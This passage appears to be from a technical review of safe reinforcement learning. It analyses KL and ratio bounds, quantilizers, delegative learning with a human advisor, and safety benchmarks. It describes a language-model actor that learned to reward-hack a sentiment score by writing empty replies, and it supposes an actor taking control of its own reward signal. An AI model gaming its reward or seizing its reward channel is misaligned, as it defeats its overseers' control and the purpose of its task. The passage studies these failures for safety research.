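Later methods use the same bound. Liu and colleagues apply it to CVPO, whose second step has no cost constraint. Their bound on the new cost therefore starts from the old policy's cost and adds the term A/(1 − γ). Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, add a safety term to the training objective and report that CPO's worst-case bound still holds. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) gives cost its own discount factor and weights the states in the divergence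 accordingly. A lower discount factor for cost would tighten the bound, but only by giving less weight to distant harm.

### Capping the ratio

KL divergence permits large increases in failure because it is an average. An actor can make a rare disaster many times more likely and pay little for it, as long as the disaster remains fairly rare. A stricter rule limits the ratio itself. If no episode is more than M times as likely under the actor as under the advisor, we can add up the probabilities of all the failing episodes and get

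f_π ≤ M · f_μ.

The logarithm of the largest ratio, M, is the maximum Rényi divergence, or Rényi divergence of infinite order. If M = 10 and the advisor fails in 0.1% of episodes, the actor fails in at most 1%. The logarithm of 10 is 2.30 nats, and a KL limit of that size would allow the actor to fail in 43% of episodes. The multiplicative bound is also proportional to the advisor's failure rate, so if the advisor becomes a thousand times safer, the bound falls by a factor of a thousand. It holds for every non-negative cost, so the designer doesn't have to specify what the harm is.

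An exact KL penalty also produces a cap of this kind. For a single choice, the best actor's ratio π*(a)/μ(a) is exp(r(a)/β)/Z, which can't exceed exp((r_max − r_min)/β). In the workshop with β = 5, this gives a cap of e² ≈ 7.4 before any training. The largest actual ratio is 2.99, for *fast*, so the actor's risk is at most 2.99 · 0.78% = 2.3%, which is much closer to the true 1.4% than the KL bound of 9%.

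### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor based a decision rule on the ratio cap while she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of AI safety. She was concerned about an agent whose goal leaves out something its operators care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash.

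Her alternative, the quantilizer, needs a base distribution over actions that is acceptably safe, such as the choices people would make. It ranks the actions by expected reward, keeps the top-ranked ones that together hold a fraction q of the base distribution's probability, and draws an action from those. Each action's probability rises by a factor of at most 1/q. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore has at most ten times the base distribution's expected cost, whatever the cost function. Among all rules with this guarantee, it earns the highest expected reward.

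In the workshop, with the advisor as the base, the best tenth of the probability is all of *fast* (0.02) and part of *careful* (0.08). After rescaling, the robot goes *fast* 20% of the time and *careful* 80%. It earns 6.8 at a risk of 2.8%, well below the guaranteed limit of 7.8%. The KL-penalised actor with β = 2 has almost the same risk and almost the same largest ratio, but it still stops occasionally and earns 6.63.

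Long episodes are a problem for quantilizers too, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If we apply a cap of 10 at each junction separately, the actor may turn left every time, because 10% times 10 is 100%. Over three junctions, the ratio for the whole episode is then 10³ = 1,000, which raises a failure rate of 0.1% to 100%. Even a cap of 1.1 per step compounds to almost 14,000 over 100 steps.

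One way around this is to assume more about the advisor. Suppose its chance of failing at the next step is at most ρ in every state, including states it would never enter on its own. A cap of M per step then keeps the actor's chance of failing to at most M · ρ at each step, and at most T · M · ρ over T steps. With ρ = 1 in 100,000, M = 10 and T = 100, the total is at most 1%. Expert Guided Policy Optimization relies on a similar assumption about its expert driver. The advisor at the junctions doesn't satisfy the assumption, because its chance of falling in at the third junction is 10%.

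Another way is to enforce the cap over the whole episode. Since the environment's factors cancel, a program can calculate the current ratio from the two policies' action probabilities alone. It lets the actor choose only if every possible next action would keep the ratio within M. Otherwise the advisor chooses, which leaves the ratio unchanged. This guarantee is sound, but the actor can use up the allowed ratio quickly. Suppose the workshop's robot makes repeated crossings with the β = 5 actor and M = 10. If it goes *careful* every time, the ratio after five crossings is 4.4, and one *fast* could raise it to 13, so the actor loses control for the rest of the episode without having done anything dangerous.

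A third version caps the ratio of the actor's discounted time in each state to the advisor's. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the advisor spends 1% of its discounted time near the edge of a table, where every step has a cost of 1. The advisor's discounted cost is then 1, and with a cap of 3 the actor's is at most 3. Unlike Achiam and colleagues' bound, this one has no further factor for the horizon. When the environment's transition probabilities are fully known, a polynomial-time algorithm can find the best policy under a penalty on this ratio. In a real task, the designer would have to estimate how often the advisor visits its rarest states, which are often the dangerous ones.

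### Asking the advisor for help

Every bound so far weakens as the actor moves away from the advisor. Delegative reinforcement learning instead allows the actor to become far better than its advisor, but requires it to ask for help whenever it isn't sure that an action is safe.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) starts from the problem of traps, which are mistakes that can never be undone. In its example, action *a* earns a reward of 1 at each step, while action *b* leads permanently to a state that earns nothing. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. An actor that doesn't know which environment it is in has no safe way to find out, so any learning algorithm does badly in at least one of them. Algorithms that explore at random eventually enter every trap they encounter. Most earlier theory avoids the problem by assuming that there are no traps or that the environment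 resets after each episode.

In Kosoy's setting there are no resets. At each step the actor either acts or delegates, and if it delegates, the advisor chooses the action and the actor observes the choice and its result. The actor starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the advisor's policy. It then works as follows:

1. It updates the probability of each hypothesis after every observation and discards any whose probability falls below a threshold.
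2. At regular intervals it picks one surviving hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and plans the best policy for it.
3. Before each action, it checks whether every surviving hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking that action. If so, it acts. If not, it delegates.
4. If it discards the hypothesis it was following, it takes any action that passes the same check until the interval ends, or delegates if there is none.

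In the example with two environments, suppose the advisor always takes the safe action. Each hypothesis rules out the action the actor would choose under the other, so the actor delegates. The advisor takes *a*, which eliminates the second hypothesis, and the actor never has to delegate again. The check in step 3 restricts the actor to actions the advisor might take, as a finite D(π‖μ) does, but here the actor must infer which actions those are.

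Kosoy assumes that the advisor is "ε-sane", meaning that in every state it never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and it takes some long-run optimal action with probability above ε. Such an advisor can be very inefficient. If there are no traps, an advisor that chooses uniformly at random among three actions is ε-sane for any ε below one third, so an actor that always delegated could lose a constant share of the possible reward.

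Her theorem limits the regret, which is the reward lost compared with the best policy for the true environment. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total available is roughly the horizon, 1/(1 − γ). The regret grows as the horizon to the power 3/4, and the number of delegations as the horizon to the power 1/4. If we ignore constants, an actor with a horizon of 10,000 steps loses about 1,000 units of reward, or 10% of the total, and delegates about 10 times. With a horizon of 100 million steps, it loses about 1% and delegates about 100 times.

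The constants are large, however, and depend on the number of hypotheses, the number of actions, ε, and a measure of how serious recoverable mistakes are. With ten hypotheses, three actions, ε = 0.1 and a value of 1 for that measure, the bound on regret is smaller than the total reward only when the horizon exceeds about 60 million steps, even if the one constant that the theorem leaves unspecified is 1. The theorem is best read as a proof that learning among traps is possible with a little help, not as a forecast of how much help a robot would need.

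The actor can also discard the true hypothesis by bad luck, and then the check in step 3 no longer protects the actor. The threshold for discarding a hypothesis falls as the horizon grows, so this mistake becomes less likely and the actor becomes more cautious. The proof covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, and the true environment has to be among the hypotheses.

### How sane an advisor has to be

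Before the 2019 result, two essays relaxed the assumptions about the advisor in stages. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the actor can't observe the reward and must also learn it from the advisor. The advisor needn't be perfect, but it must choose the optimal action more often than any other and become more reliable as the planning horizon grows. The essay argues that some prior knowledge of this kind is necessary because an action could be a trap in one possible world and essential in another, with nothing observable beforehand to distinguish the two.

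*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* lets the actor observe the reward, so it can require much less of the advisor, which only has to avoid catastrophic actions and sometimes take a nearly optimal one. It also allows for "corrupt" states, where the advisor and the reward signal are no longer reliable, provided that the advisor doesn't lead the actor into them. The essay acknowledges that this is still unrealistic for human advisors. The theory also assumes that the advisor can already avoid any catastrophe, which excludes a use Kosoy cares about, in which an AI system prevents catastrophes that people can't prevent themselves.

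A condition that rules out all risk may leave no permitted actions, because a human driver has some small chance of a fatal error on every journey. Kosoy has suggested replacing it with a limit on Rényi divergence from the advisor's policy, as in quantilizers. If the advisor loses long-term value very slowly, any policy with a small enough divergence from it also loses value slowly. The actor would then learn the best policy within that limit, which she informally describes as sufficiently human-like behaviour. Its regret would be measured against that policy instead of the true optimum, so the actor could no longer become arbitrarily better than its advisor.

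She offered this as a direction for research, and long horizons remain a problem for it. If the advisor's chance of an irreversible mistake is at most one in a million per step in every state, a cap of 10 per step keeps the actor's total chance below 10% over 10,000 steps. To keep the actor's total chance at 1% over 60 million steps, the advisor's chance would have to be below about 2 in 100 billion per step.

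## Setting and measuring the trade-off between safety and reward

The bounds so far take the distance between the actor and the advisor as given. In training, that distance depends on which quantity the designer fixes. This can be the KL coefficient β, a limit on the divergence itself, or a limit on cost that the program meets by adjusting a coefficient during training.

### What to hold fixed

In the workshop, a KL-regularised actor with β = 2.8 has a risk of 2.0% and an actor-to-advisor KL of 0.37 nats. A designer who wants a 2% risk could therefore fix β at 2.8, the KL budget at 0.37 nats or the cost limit at 2%. These choices give the same risk in the original workshop, but different risks if the task changes.

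| Held fixed | Original workshop | All rewards double | *Fast* fails 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2.8 | 2.0% | 4.4% | 3.2% |
| KL budget of 0.37 nats | 2.0% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| cost limit of 2% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Doubling the rewards weakens the effect of a fixed β, so the actor goes *fast* more often. It doesn't affect a KL budget, because the most rewarding policy within 0.37 nats is the same in any units. But if the floor becomes slippery, neither β nor the budget changes, since neither depends on the failure rate. With a cost limit, the program does adjust the trade-off, but only after it has measured the higher failure rate.

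To enforce a KL budget, the program raises β when the divergence is over the budget and lowers it when the divergence is under. To enforce a cost limit, it can update β from the measured cost the way Lagrangian training updates λ, as SaGui does. This rule can't make the actor safer than the advisor if it controls only how close the two are. The workshop's advisor has a risk of 0.78%, so with a limit of 0.5%, β would grow forever and the actor would never meet the limit.

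### The price of closeness

Using β to control risk also earns less reward than limiting risk directly. The best policy under a direct 2% limit on risk chooses *fast* in one crossing in nine and *careful* in the rest, and earns 6.44. The KL-regularised actor with β = 2.8 has almost exactly the same risk but earns 6.07. It earns less mainly because it stops in 7% of crossings, which it does because the advisor often stops.

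| Risk limit | Best reward under a direct limit | Reward of the KL-regularised actor | β | Price of closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.00 | 4.39 | 12.5 | 1.61 |
| 2% | 6.44 | 6.07 | 2.8 | 0.37 |
| 5% | 7.78 | 7.76 | 1.27 | 0.02 |

The designer can avoid most of this loss with a reliable cost signal. With β fixed at 1 and a separate multiplier of about 30 on failures, the actor has a risk of 2% and earns 6.43. It still learns from the advisor but rarely stops.

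A theorem about language models describes a similar loss. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with a KL penalty that ties it to a reference model. The reference answers correctly with probability q. The divergence over all answers splits into a part for the total probability of being correct, a part for the mix of correct answers and a part for the mix of wrong ones. The best policy keeps both mixes as they are in the reference, which leaves only the total probability of a correct answer, Z, to choose. With the penalty β · D(π‖μ), where μ is the reference, the best value satisfies

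ln( Z/(1 − Z) ) = ln( q/(1 − q) ) + 1/β.

With the penalty β · D(μ‖π), it is

Z = ( 1 − β + √( (1 − β)² + 4βq ) ) / 2.

If the reference is sometimes wrong and sometimes right, Z is below 1 in both cases for every positive β. For a reference that is correct 60% of the time, the values are:

| β | Correct answers with D(π‖μ) | Correct answers with D(μ‖π) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.3% | 77.5% |
| 0.5 | 91.7% | 85.2% |
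| 0.1 | 99.997% | 96.2% |

The gap exists in both directions, but with D(π‖μ) it becomes negligible at small β. The proposed remedy, CoKL, penalises only changes in the mix of correct answers. In one experiment, the language model Qwen3-1.7B learned mathematics and then general chat. On a scale where 100 is the mathematics score before chat training and 0 is the score after chat training without a penalty, the model scored 26 with D(π‖μ), 73 with D(μ‖π) and 75 with CoKL. So D(π‖μ) preserved the old skill much less well, despite having the smaller gap in theory. The theorem concerns correctness, not harm. CoKL also needs a program that can recognise a correct answer, and a robot rarely has an equally reliable check that a plan is safe.

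An actor-advisor pair can still be worthwhile if it prevents failures during training, or if one advisor serves many tasks. Suppose that training an advisor causes 300 failures, and that each actor then causes 5 failures while learning its task instead of 80. The pair breaks even at four tasks, with 320 failures either way, and avoids 75 failures on each task after that. If the advisor trains in a controlled environment, as the guide of Yang and colleagues does, 300 collisions there may also be preferable to one in the real task.

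### Why a multiplier overshoots

A multiplier adjusted to meet a safety limit usually overshoots the correct value. Suppose the workshop's actor starts by always going *fast*, and the limit on failure probability is 5%. In each round, the program adds 100 times the excess failure probability to the multiplier, λ. The actor then raises its probability of going *fast* by 0.025 · (4 − 0.09λ), where the bracketed term is the net gain from going *fast* instead of *careful*. The correct value of λ is 44.4, as before.

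| Round | λ, plain rule | Risk, plain rule | λ, with proportional term | Risk, with proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 45 | 10.0% | 63 | 8.7% |
| 20 | 80 | 4.6% | 58 | 4.3% |
| 26 | 67 | 1.0% | 46 | 3.5% |
| 43 | 16 | 5.4% | 41 | 5.2% |
| 53 | 41 | 9.0% | 46 | 5.4% |

Under the plain rule, λ passes the right value in round 9, when the actor has only just begun to respond. λ keeps rising while the risk is above the 5% limit, so it peaks at about the time the risk falls to that limit. By then λ is nearly twice what it should be, and it pushes the actor all the way to *careful*. λ then falls while the risk is below 5%, becomes too low, and lets the risk climb back to 9%.

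*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains this with control theory. The plain rule adds up past excesses, which engineers call integral control. A poorly tuned integral controller lags a quarter of a cycle behind the quantity it controls. The delay gets worse when λ changes more slowly than the policy, as convergence proofs assume it does.

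Stooke and colleagues add one term proportional to the current excess and another based on how the cost is changing. In the last two columns of the table, a proportional term of 500 times the excess reduces the second peak in risk from 9.0% to 5.4%. The term based on the change in cost can act before the cost reaches the limit, but they warn that it may cause instability. In one Safety Gym task where cost and λ had oscillated throughout training, the controller with both terms damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations.

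Oscillation remains a problem despite this fix. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that adding a multiplier to a standard algorithm takes little code but can cause oscillation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that a network that gives each state its own multiplier makes the oscillation worse, partly because it can penalise safe states near hazards. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) updates the multiplier with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. The plain and proportional rules are special cases of this controller. The paper tests it only in simulation.

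Another approach is to raise the penalty weight before the actor reaches the limit. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a barrier that sets the weight to 1/(τ · slack), where the slack is the distance to the limit and τ is also the highest possible weight. In the workshop with a 5% limit and τ = 50, the weight is 0.5 at a risk of 1%, 2 at 4% and 20 at 4.9%. The actor settles at about 4.96% and loses only 0.02 units of reward. If τ were below 44.4, the weight could never rise enough to stop the actor from always going *fast*. The paper presents an ordinary multiplier as having no effect within the limit, which isn't generally true. In the example above, λ is close to 80 when the risk falls below 5%.

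*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) balances reward and safety without a multiplier. The method calculates one update that would increase reward and another that would reduce predicted risk. If the two conflict, it removes the component of each that opposes the other, then combines what remains. With exact gradients and small enough steps, the combined update improves both objectives. In a simulated emergency-braking problem, the policy stayed safe from every tested starting state and came within 1.05% of the optimum on average. The guarantee is an idealisation, because exact gradients are not available in most robot training.

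### What a result should include

Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPO*, separate the final policy's cost from the total cost of all the policies that came before it, and treat rare, very costly episodes as a further problem. For an actor-advisor pair, a useful report contains:

- the return of the final policy, and whether the advisor was active in the test;
- its average cost, next to the limit;
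- the cumulative cost during the actor's training;
- the tail cost, with the fraction of episodes it covers;
- the cost of training the advisor, in failures and in experience, and where those failures happened.

Some researchers combine return and cost into a ratio, which can rank the wrong policy higher. In the workshop, always going *careful* earns 6 units per percentage point of risk, while the best policy at 2% risk earns 3.2 units per point. An owner who accepts a 2% risk would prefer the second policy because it earns more in total. A ratio also doesn't show whether either policy met its limit.

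### What the costs in Safety Gymnasium mean

Much of the recent evidence comes from the simulated tasks of Safety Gymnasium, which builds on the older Safety Gym. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a unified benchmark. In the navigation tasks, according to *SB-TRPO* (2025), the robot incurs a cost when it touches or displaces a hazard or leaves a safe region. In the velocity tasks, it incurs a cost when it moves too fast. The scale of the costs varies between tasks. The reward in the goal tasks includes a signal for moving towards the goal, so a robot that moves away from the goal can have a negative return.

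These costs seldom represent anything as severe as a fatal accident. In a task where each unsafe step costs 1, an episode cost of 10 can mean ten steps inside one hazard zone or ten brief contacts with obstacles, and the robot continues afterwards. A limit of 10 therefore permits some unsafe behaviour in every episode and doesn't represent a 10% chance of failure.

### When caution prevents learning

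A risk-averse policy can do badly because it never finds the safe way to complete its task. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with WCSAC, which limits the tail of the cost distribution.

McCarthy and colleagues used a grid maze with two routes to a goal. The short route usually costs 2, but it costs 20 if a guard is present. The long route always costs 4. The average cost of the worst 5% of episodes must not exceed 5. With a guard present 10% of the time, the short route averages only 3.8, but its worst 5% of episodes all cost 20, so only the long route meets the limit. They trained each method ten times, for 500,000 steps, and counted the runs that found the long route.

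| Method | Guard present 15% of the time | Guard present 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian, limit on the average | 0% | 0% |
| WCSAC, limit on the tail | 60% | 30% |
| Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic (ORAC) | 100% | 80% |

SAC-Lagrangian always took the short route, as its objective implies. When WCSAC failed, it took neither route, apparently because it had overestimated the cost of the long one and stopped exploring it.

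ORAC keeps WCSAC's risk-averse policy but collects data with a second, more exploratory policy. This second policy uses the high end of several critics' reward estimates and the low end of their tail-cost estimates. It also gives cost less weight when the estimated tail cost is below the limit. For example, with a limit of 5 and an estimate of 4, the weight falls from λ = 3 to 2.

McCarthy and colleagues use a KL budget to limit how far the explorer can diverge from the risk-averse policy. The budget starts at 4 nats and shrinks to zero over training. The two policies form an actor-advisor pair, and the designer keeps the advisor, which is the risk-averse policy. The initial budget is generous, since 4 nats allow the mean of a Gaussian policy to move about 2.8 standard deviations. They do not claim that exploration is safe.

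On two Safety Gymnasium tasks, the gains over WCSAC were small. Both methods in the table limit the average cost of the worst half of episodes, and the limit here was 10. Each episode lasted 400 steps, and the results are averages over ten training runs.

| Task | Method | Return | Mean cost | Mean cost of worst half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reach a goal | WCSAC | 33.8 | 5.0 | 8.7 |
| reach a goal | ORAC | 34.2 | 4.9 | 8.9 |
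| press buttons | WCSAC | 14.2 | 6.7 | 11.9 |
| press buttons | ORAC | 13.9 | 5.4 | 9.6 |

On the button task, ORAC met the limit and WCSAC narrowly missed it. With a stricter limit on the worst quarter of episodes, ORAC's return was 11.2 and WCSAC's was 10.1. McCarthy and colleagues call ORAC's return significantly higher, but the standard deviations were above 3, and ORAC's tail cost was also higher, at 12.7 compared with 11.4. The evidence from these tasks that ORAC improves the trade-off in general is much weaker than the evidence from the maze that caution can block learning.

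The building-management experiment shows how much return an agent can lose by limiting cost in its worst episodes. The agent had to keep a building comfortable through random power cuts without using too much electricity from the grid. SAC-Lagrangian had a return of −606 but exceeded the cost limit of 720 even on average. ORAC brought the mean cost of the worst 5% of episodes down to 703, but its return was −1,299. WCSAC achieved a similar tail cost with a return of −1,418.

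### Scaling actions down

Dawood, Siddiquie and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling*, leave the actor to pursue reward and train a separate regulator to weaken its actions. The regulator multiplies each component of an action, such as the torque on one joint, by a factor ρ between 0 and 1. For each component, its loss has the form

10 · (estimated future cost of the scaled action) − 0.0015 · ln ρ.

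The first term favours weaker actions. The second grows without limit as ρ approaches zero, so the regulator can't achieve safety by stopping the robot. If the estimated cost of a one-dimensional action is proportional to ρ and equals q at full strength, the best ρ is the smaller of 0.00015/q and 1. An estimated cost of only 0.0003 at full strength then halves the action. The researchers chose the two weights by trial on one task, so the method has the same tuning problem as a fixed β.

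It also relies on weaker actions being safer. This suits the five velocity tasks in the experiments, where a simulated robot incurs a cost if it moves too fast. A car that needs to brake hard would be a counterexample, because weaker braking makes a collision more likely.

The headline 126-fold reduction in cumulative cost is the largest gap among many comparisons. The table gives each competitor's cumulative training cost as a multiple of the cost for the regulator built on TD3, a standard learning algorithm. Each method had three training runs. PPO-PID uses Stooke and colleagues' controller, SRCPO is a single-policy method that limits tail risk, and SEditor is Yu and colleagues' safety editor.

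| Competitor | Ant | HalfCheetah | Swimmer | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-PID | 60 | 20 | 34 | 126 | 5.2 |
| SRCPO | 36 | 16 | 59 | 34 | 2.7 |
| SEditor | 25 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 1.7 |

The regulator's advantage over SEditor, which also has a second network for safety, is below 4 on every task except Ant. The regulator's return was higher on four of the five tasks and 20% lower on Swimmer. On Walker2d, SEditor's cumulative cost was less than half that of the regulator built on SAC. Dawood and colleagues' claim that the regulator has the lowest cumulative cost on every task is therefore true only if one picks the better version of the regulator for each task.

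The regulator exceeded its stated cost budget of zero. In a robustness test, its cumulative cost after a million steps was 412 without added noise and 849 at the highest noise level, while return fell from 2,571 to 1,510. Dawood and colleagues describe the cost as bounded, but the totals were still rising when the test ended.

### A rival with one policy

SHAPO changes how a single policy is updated, without using an advisor, and designers can add it to several existing methods. Each update first finds a small change that would make the policy worse, within a limit on KL divergence. It then calculates the gradient at that worse policy and applies it to the original policy. Mani and colleagues interpret this as preparing for the possibility that the current policy is worse than it appears from the data.

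One worked example uses a Gaussian policy with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a KL limit of 0.005 nats. For actions three standard deviations from the mean, which the policy rarely takes, the update is about 30% larger than usual if the action is unsafe and about 24% smaller if it is good. For actions one standard deviation away, the update changes by about 1% in both cases.

Mani and colleagues added SHAPO to four constrained methods and trained each version five times. Two tasks involved navigation with a cost limit of 10, and in the other two a simulated robot had to run without falling. SHAPO improved safety, reward or both in every comparison. The starting value of λ strongly affects the balance between return and cost, so they also tried several starting values for a method with Stooke and colleagues' controller, and SHAPO helped at every one. Applying the same idea only to the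 critic could increase cost.

The tail results are encouraging but incomplete. On Ant, SHAPO reduced the 95th percentile of episode cost. On Walker2d that percentile stayed near 1, meaning a fall, so Mani and colleagues report the 80th instead. They also kept the original methods' settings fixed while tuning two new ones for SHAPO, which may account for part of its advantage. None of the four methods has a separately trained advisor, so the experiment can't show whether SHAPO is better than an actor-advisor pair. A pair has to prevent enough failures, or serve enough tasks, to justify the extra work of training the advisor.

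### Comparisons that don't hold across papers

Tasks with the same name can measure different kinds of harm. On Ant and Walker2d, Dawood and colleagues count excessive speed, while Mani and colleagues count falls, so a lower number in one paper doesn't mean its robot is safer.

Cost limits need a common unit before they can be compared. *Safe CoR* (2024) sets a limit of 0.025 on a Safety Gym goal task. If this is a cost per step, it corresponds to 10 in a 400-step episode or 25 in a 1,000-step episode. This conversion isn't enough to make McCarthy and colleagues' results comparable, because they lengthened the simulator's time step to speed up training, so the robot covers more ground in each step.

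Cumulative costs can be compared only over the same amount of training, and tail costs only for the same fraction of episodes. Relative improvements can also mislead when the baseline is close to zero. Dawood and colleagues report that the SAC regulator improved return on Walker2d by 20,440% over RESPO, another constrained method, and by 195% over SEditor. The first figure is so large mainly because RESPO's return was very low.

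The results for Wang and Uchibe's coupled policies and for SAAC can't be included in a common ranking either, because the coupled method has no cost limit and SAAC was tested on different tasks. Ranking these designs would require training them on the same tasks, with the same cost limit and the same total amount of experience, including any used to train an advisor.

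## When staying close to the advisor does not keep the actor safe

An actor that stays close to its advisor can still be dangerous if the advisor's probabilities don't suit the situation. Suppose oil on the workshop floor raises the failure probability of *fast* to 30% and of *careful* to 15%. The advisor has never encountered oil, so it keeps its usual probabilities. With β = 5, the actor's divergence from the advisor is still 0.15 nats, but the actor's risk rises from 1.4% to 13.5%. The advisor's risk is now 9.3%, so copying it exactly would not have helped much.

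### Unfamiliar states

A program can often detect an unfamiliar situation because estimates it learned from different data begin to disagree. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) uses this disagreement to decide when a simulated car should ask an expert for advice. The car has to cross intersections without traffic lights. The actor controls its acceleration and braking, and a separate controller steers.

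The actor's network has several output heads, each trained on a different part of the recorded experience. Each head predicts the whole distribution of returns for every action. The actor asks for advice if either of two measurements is unusually high:

- **Disagreement between the heads.** If three heads put the average of an action's worst returns at 4, 5 and 6, the variance is 0.67. If they put it at 0, 5 and 10, the variance is 16.7, which suggests that the actor has little experience of the situation.
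- **Spread among the worst returns of the chosen action.** This can stay high however much the actor learns, for example when a building hides the traffic on the other road.

The actor's uncertainty counts as unusually high when it is above a set percentile of recent values. This threshold adapts as the actor learns, but it picks out the most uncertain recent situations whether or not they are dangerous. Once the actor asks for advice, the expert drives for several steps, and then the actor has to drive alone for several steps, even if its uncertainty is still high. This pause prevents the actor from relying on the expert, but it would be a poor way to prevent accidents.

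Abouelazm and colleagues trained each version three times. They then tested every trained actor three times, without the expert, on intersections that were new to it. The budget in the table is the share of training steps in which the actor could receive advice.

| Training | Success, 75% traffic density | Success, full traffic density |
|---|---|---|
| no expert | 67.0% | 55.3% |
| advice for 1 step at a time, 50% budget | 67.3% | 52.7% |
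| advice for 5 steps at a time, 25% budget | 69.4% | 57.7% |
| advice for 5 steps at a time, 50% budget | 73.5% | 60.7% |
| advice for 5 steps at a time, 75% budget | 64.2% | 47.1% |

The best version improved success by 5 to 7 percentage points, but the standard deviations were 3 to 7 points, so the gain is modest. With too much advice, the actor did worse than with no expert. The results don't include collisions during training, although the aim was safer exploration.

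In a further test, the trained car braked to a stop whenever the spread among its worst returns was very high, and success at 75% density rose to 76%. With another measure of disagreement between the heads, this rule gave 71% success, slightly below that version's best result without the rule.

The method measures the actor's uncertainty but not the expert's. This works in the simulator because the expert is a rule-based program with access to the exact position of every vehicle. On the oily floor, the actor would hand control to an advisor that is no better prepared for oil than the actor is. Detecting that problem requires a measure of the advisor's uncertainty.

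### When the advisor is an imitation

An advisor is often a learned imitation of a policy that people trust, such as the behaviour of careful drivers. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that we can't rely on a KL penalty towards such an imitation to control a capable actor.

Part of the problem is that imitation learning keeps D(trusted policy‖imitator) small, and this divergence hardly penalises the imitator for actions the trusted policy never takes. If the trusted driver never goes *fast* but the imitator does 1% of the time, an actor π that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the driver, D(π‖driver). If *fast* earns more reward, the actor will choose it more than 1% of the time.

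The other part of the problem is that an imitator has good reason to give such actions some probability. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every policy that a computer program could produce. It gives each program a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so simpler programs start with more weight. Their argument then runs as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the driver's recorded actions well.
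2. Extend it with an instruction to switch to maximising reward after some event that has never happened before.
3. The original and extended programs make identical predictions for all the recordings, so the data can't favour either one.
4. If the extension takes Δ bits, the extended program has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.

After the new event, the imitator therefore gives reward-maximising behaviour a weight of at least roughly 2^(−Δ), and an actor can adopt that behaviour with a divergence of about 0.69 · Δ nats from the imitator. For Δ = 20, the weight is about one in a million and the divergence about 14 nats. This divergence occurs only once, so over the next 10,000 steps it averages 0.0014 nats per step. The risk bounds for a whole episode still hold, but they depend on the imitator's failure rate instead of the driver's. If the imitator's rate is one in a million,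 a limit of 14 nats doesn't rule out any failure rate for the actor.

More recordings hardly help. They remove events from the list of things that have never happened, so the simplest remaining event takes more bits to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this number of bits grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Replacing the KL divergence with another measure of distance can make the actor less safe. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. If the workshop's advisor never goes *fast*, a limit of 5 percentage points on this distance allows the actor to go *fast* in 5% of crossings, while any finite limit on D(π‖μ) would prevent it from ever going *fast*.

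The theorem shows that a near-optimal policy exists within a modest KL budget, but it does not show that training will find it. The result implies danger only if near-maximal reward is dangerous, for example if the actor could get that reward only by taking control of its own reward signal. The ideal imitator is also impossible to compute, but Cohen and colleagues defend it as a model of very careful, open-minded prediction, so a problem that affects it could also affect better practical imitators.

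### A silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model that had learned only to predict text. The actor wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, while the unmodified model wrote the student's lines and also served as the advisor. The actor's reward was the sentiment of each student reply, scored from 0 to 1 by a separate program. The actor's network had a built-in limit on its total divergence from the advisor over the 256-token conversation, set at 10 nats in some training runs and 20 in others.

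With 20 nats of KL divergence, the actor learned to write nothing. The student then tended to reply with nothing, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Empty exchanges are short, so many of them fit into one conversation. Most of the divergence came from the first few replies. After that, the unmodified model also predicted silence, so staying silent added little divergence. With 10 nats, the actor achieved the same result only some of the time.

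GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of conversations and preferred the unmodified teacher to the 20-nat actor in 88.7% of cases and to the 10-nat actor in 84.7%. Longer conversations with the same total budget had a lower divergence per token, but empty replies were about as common with 10 nats and more common with 20. A designer should therefore monitor the total divergence as well as the average per token.

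With a KL budget of 10 nats, the actor can always do something that the advisor would do with a probability of only 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing in even 1 in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the actor is further from the people who wrote the training text than from the advisor that imitates them. This is an informed guess, because they could not measure the distance to those people.

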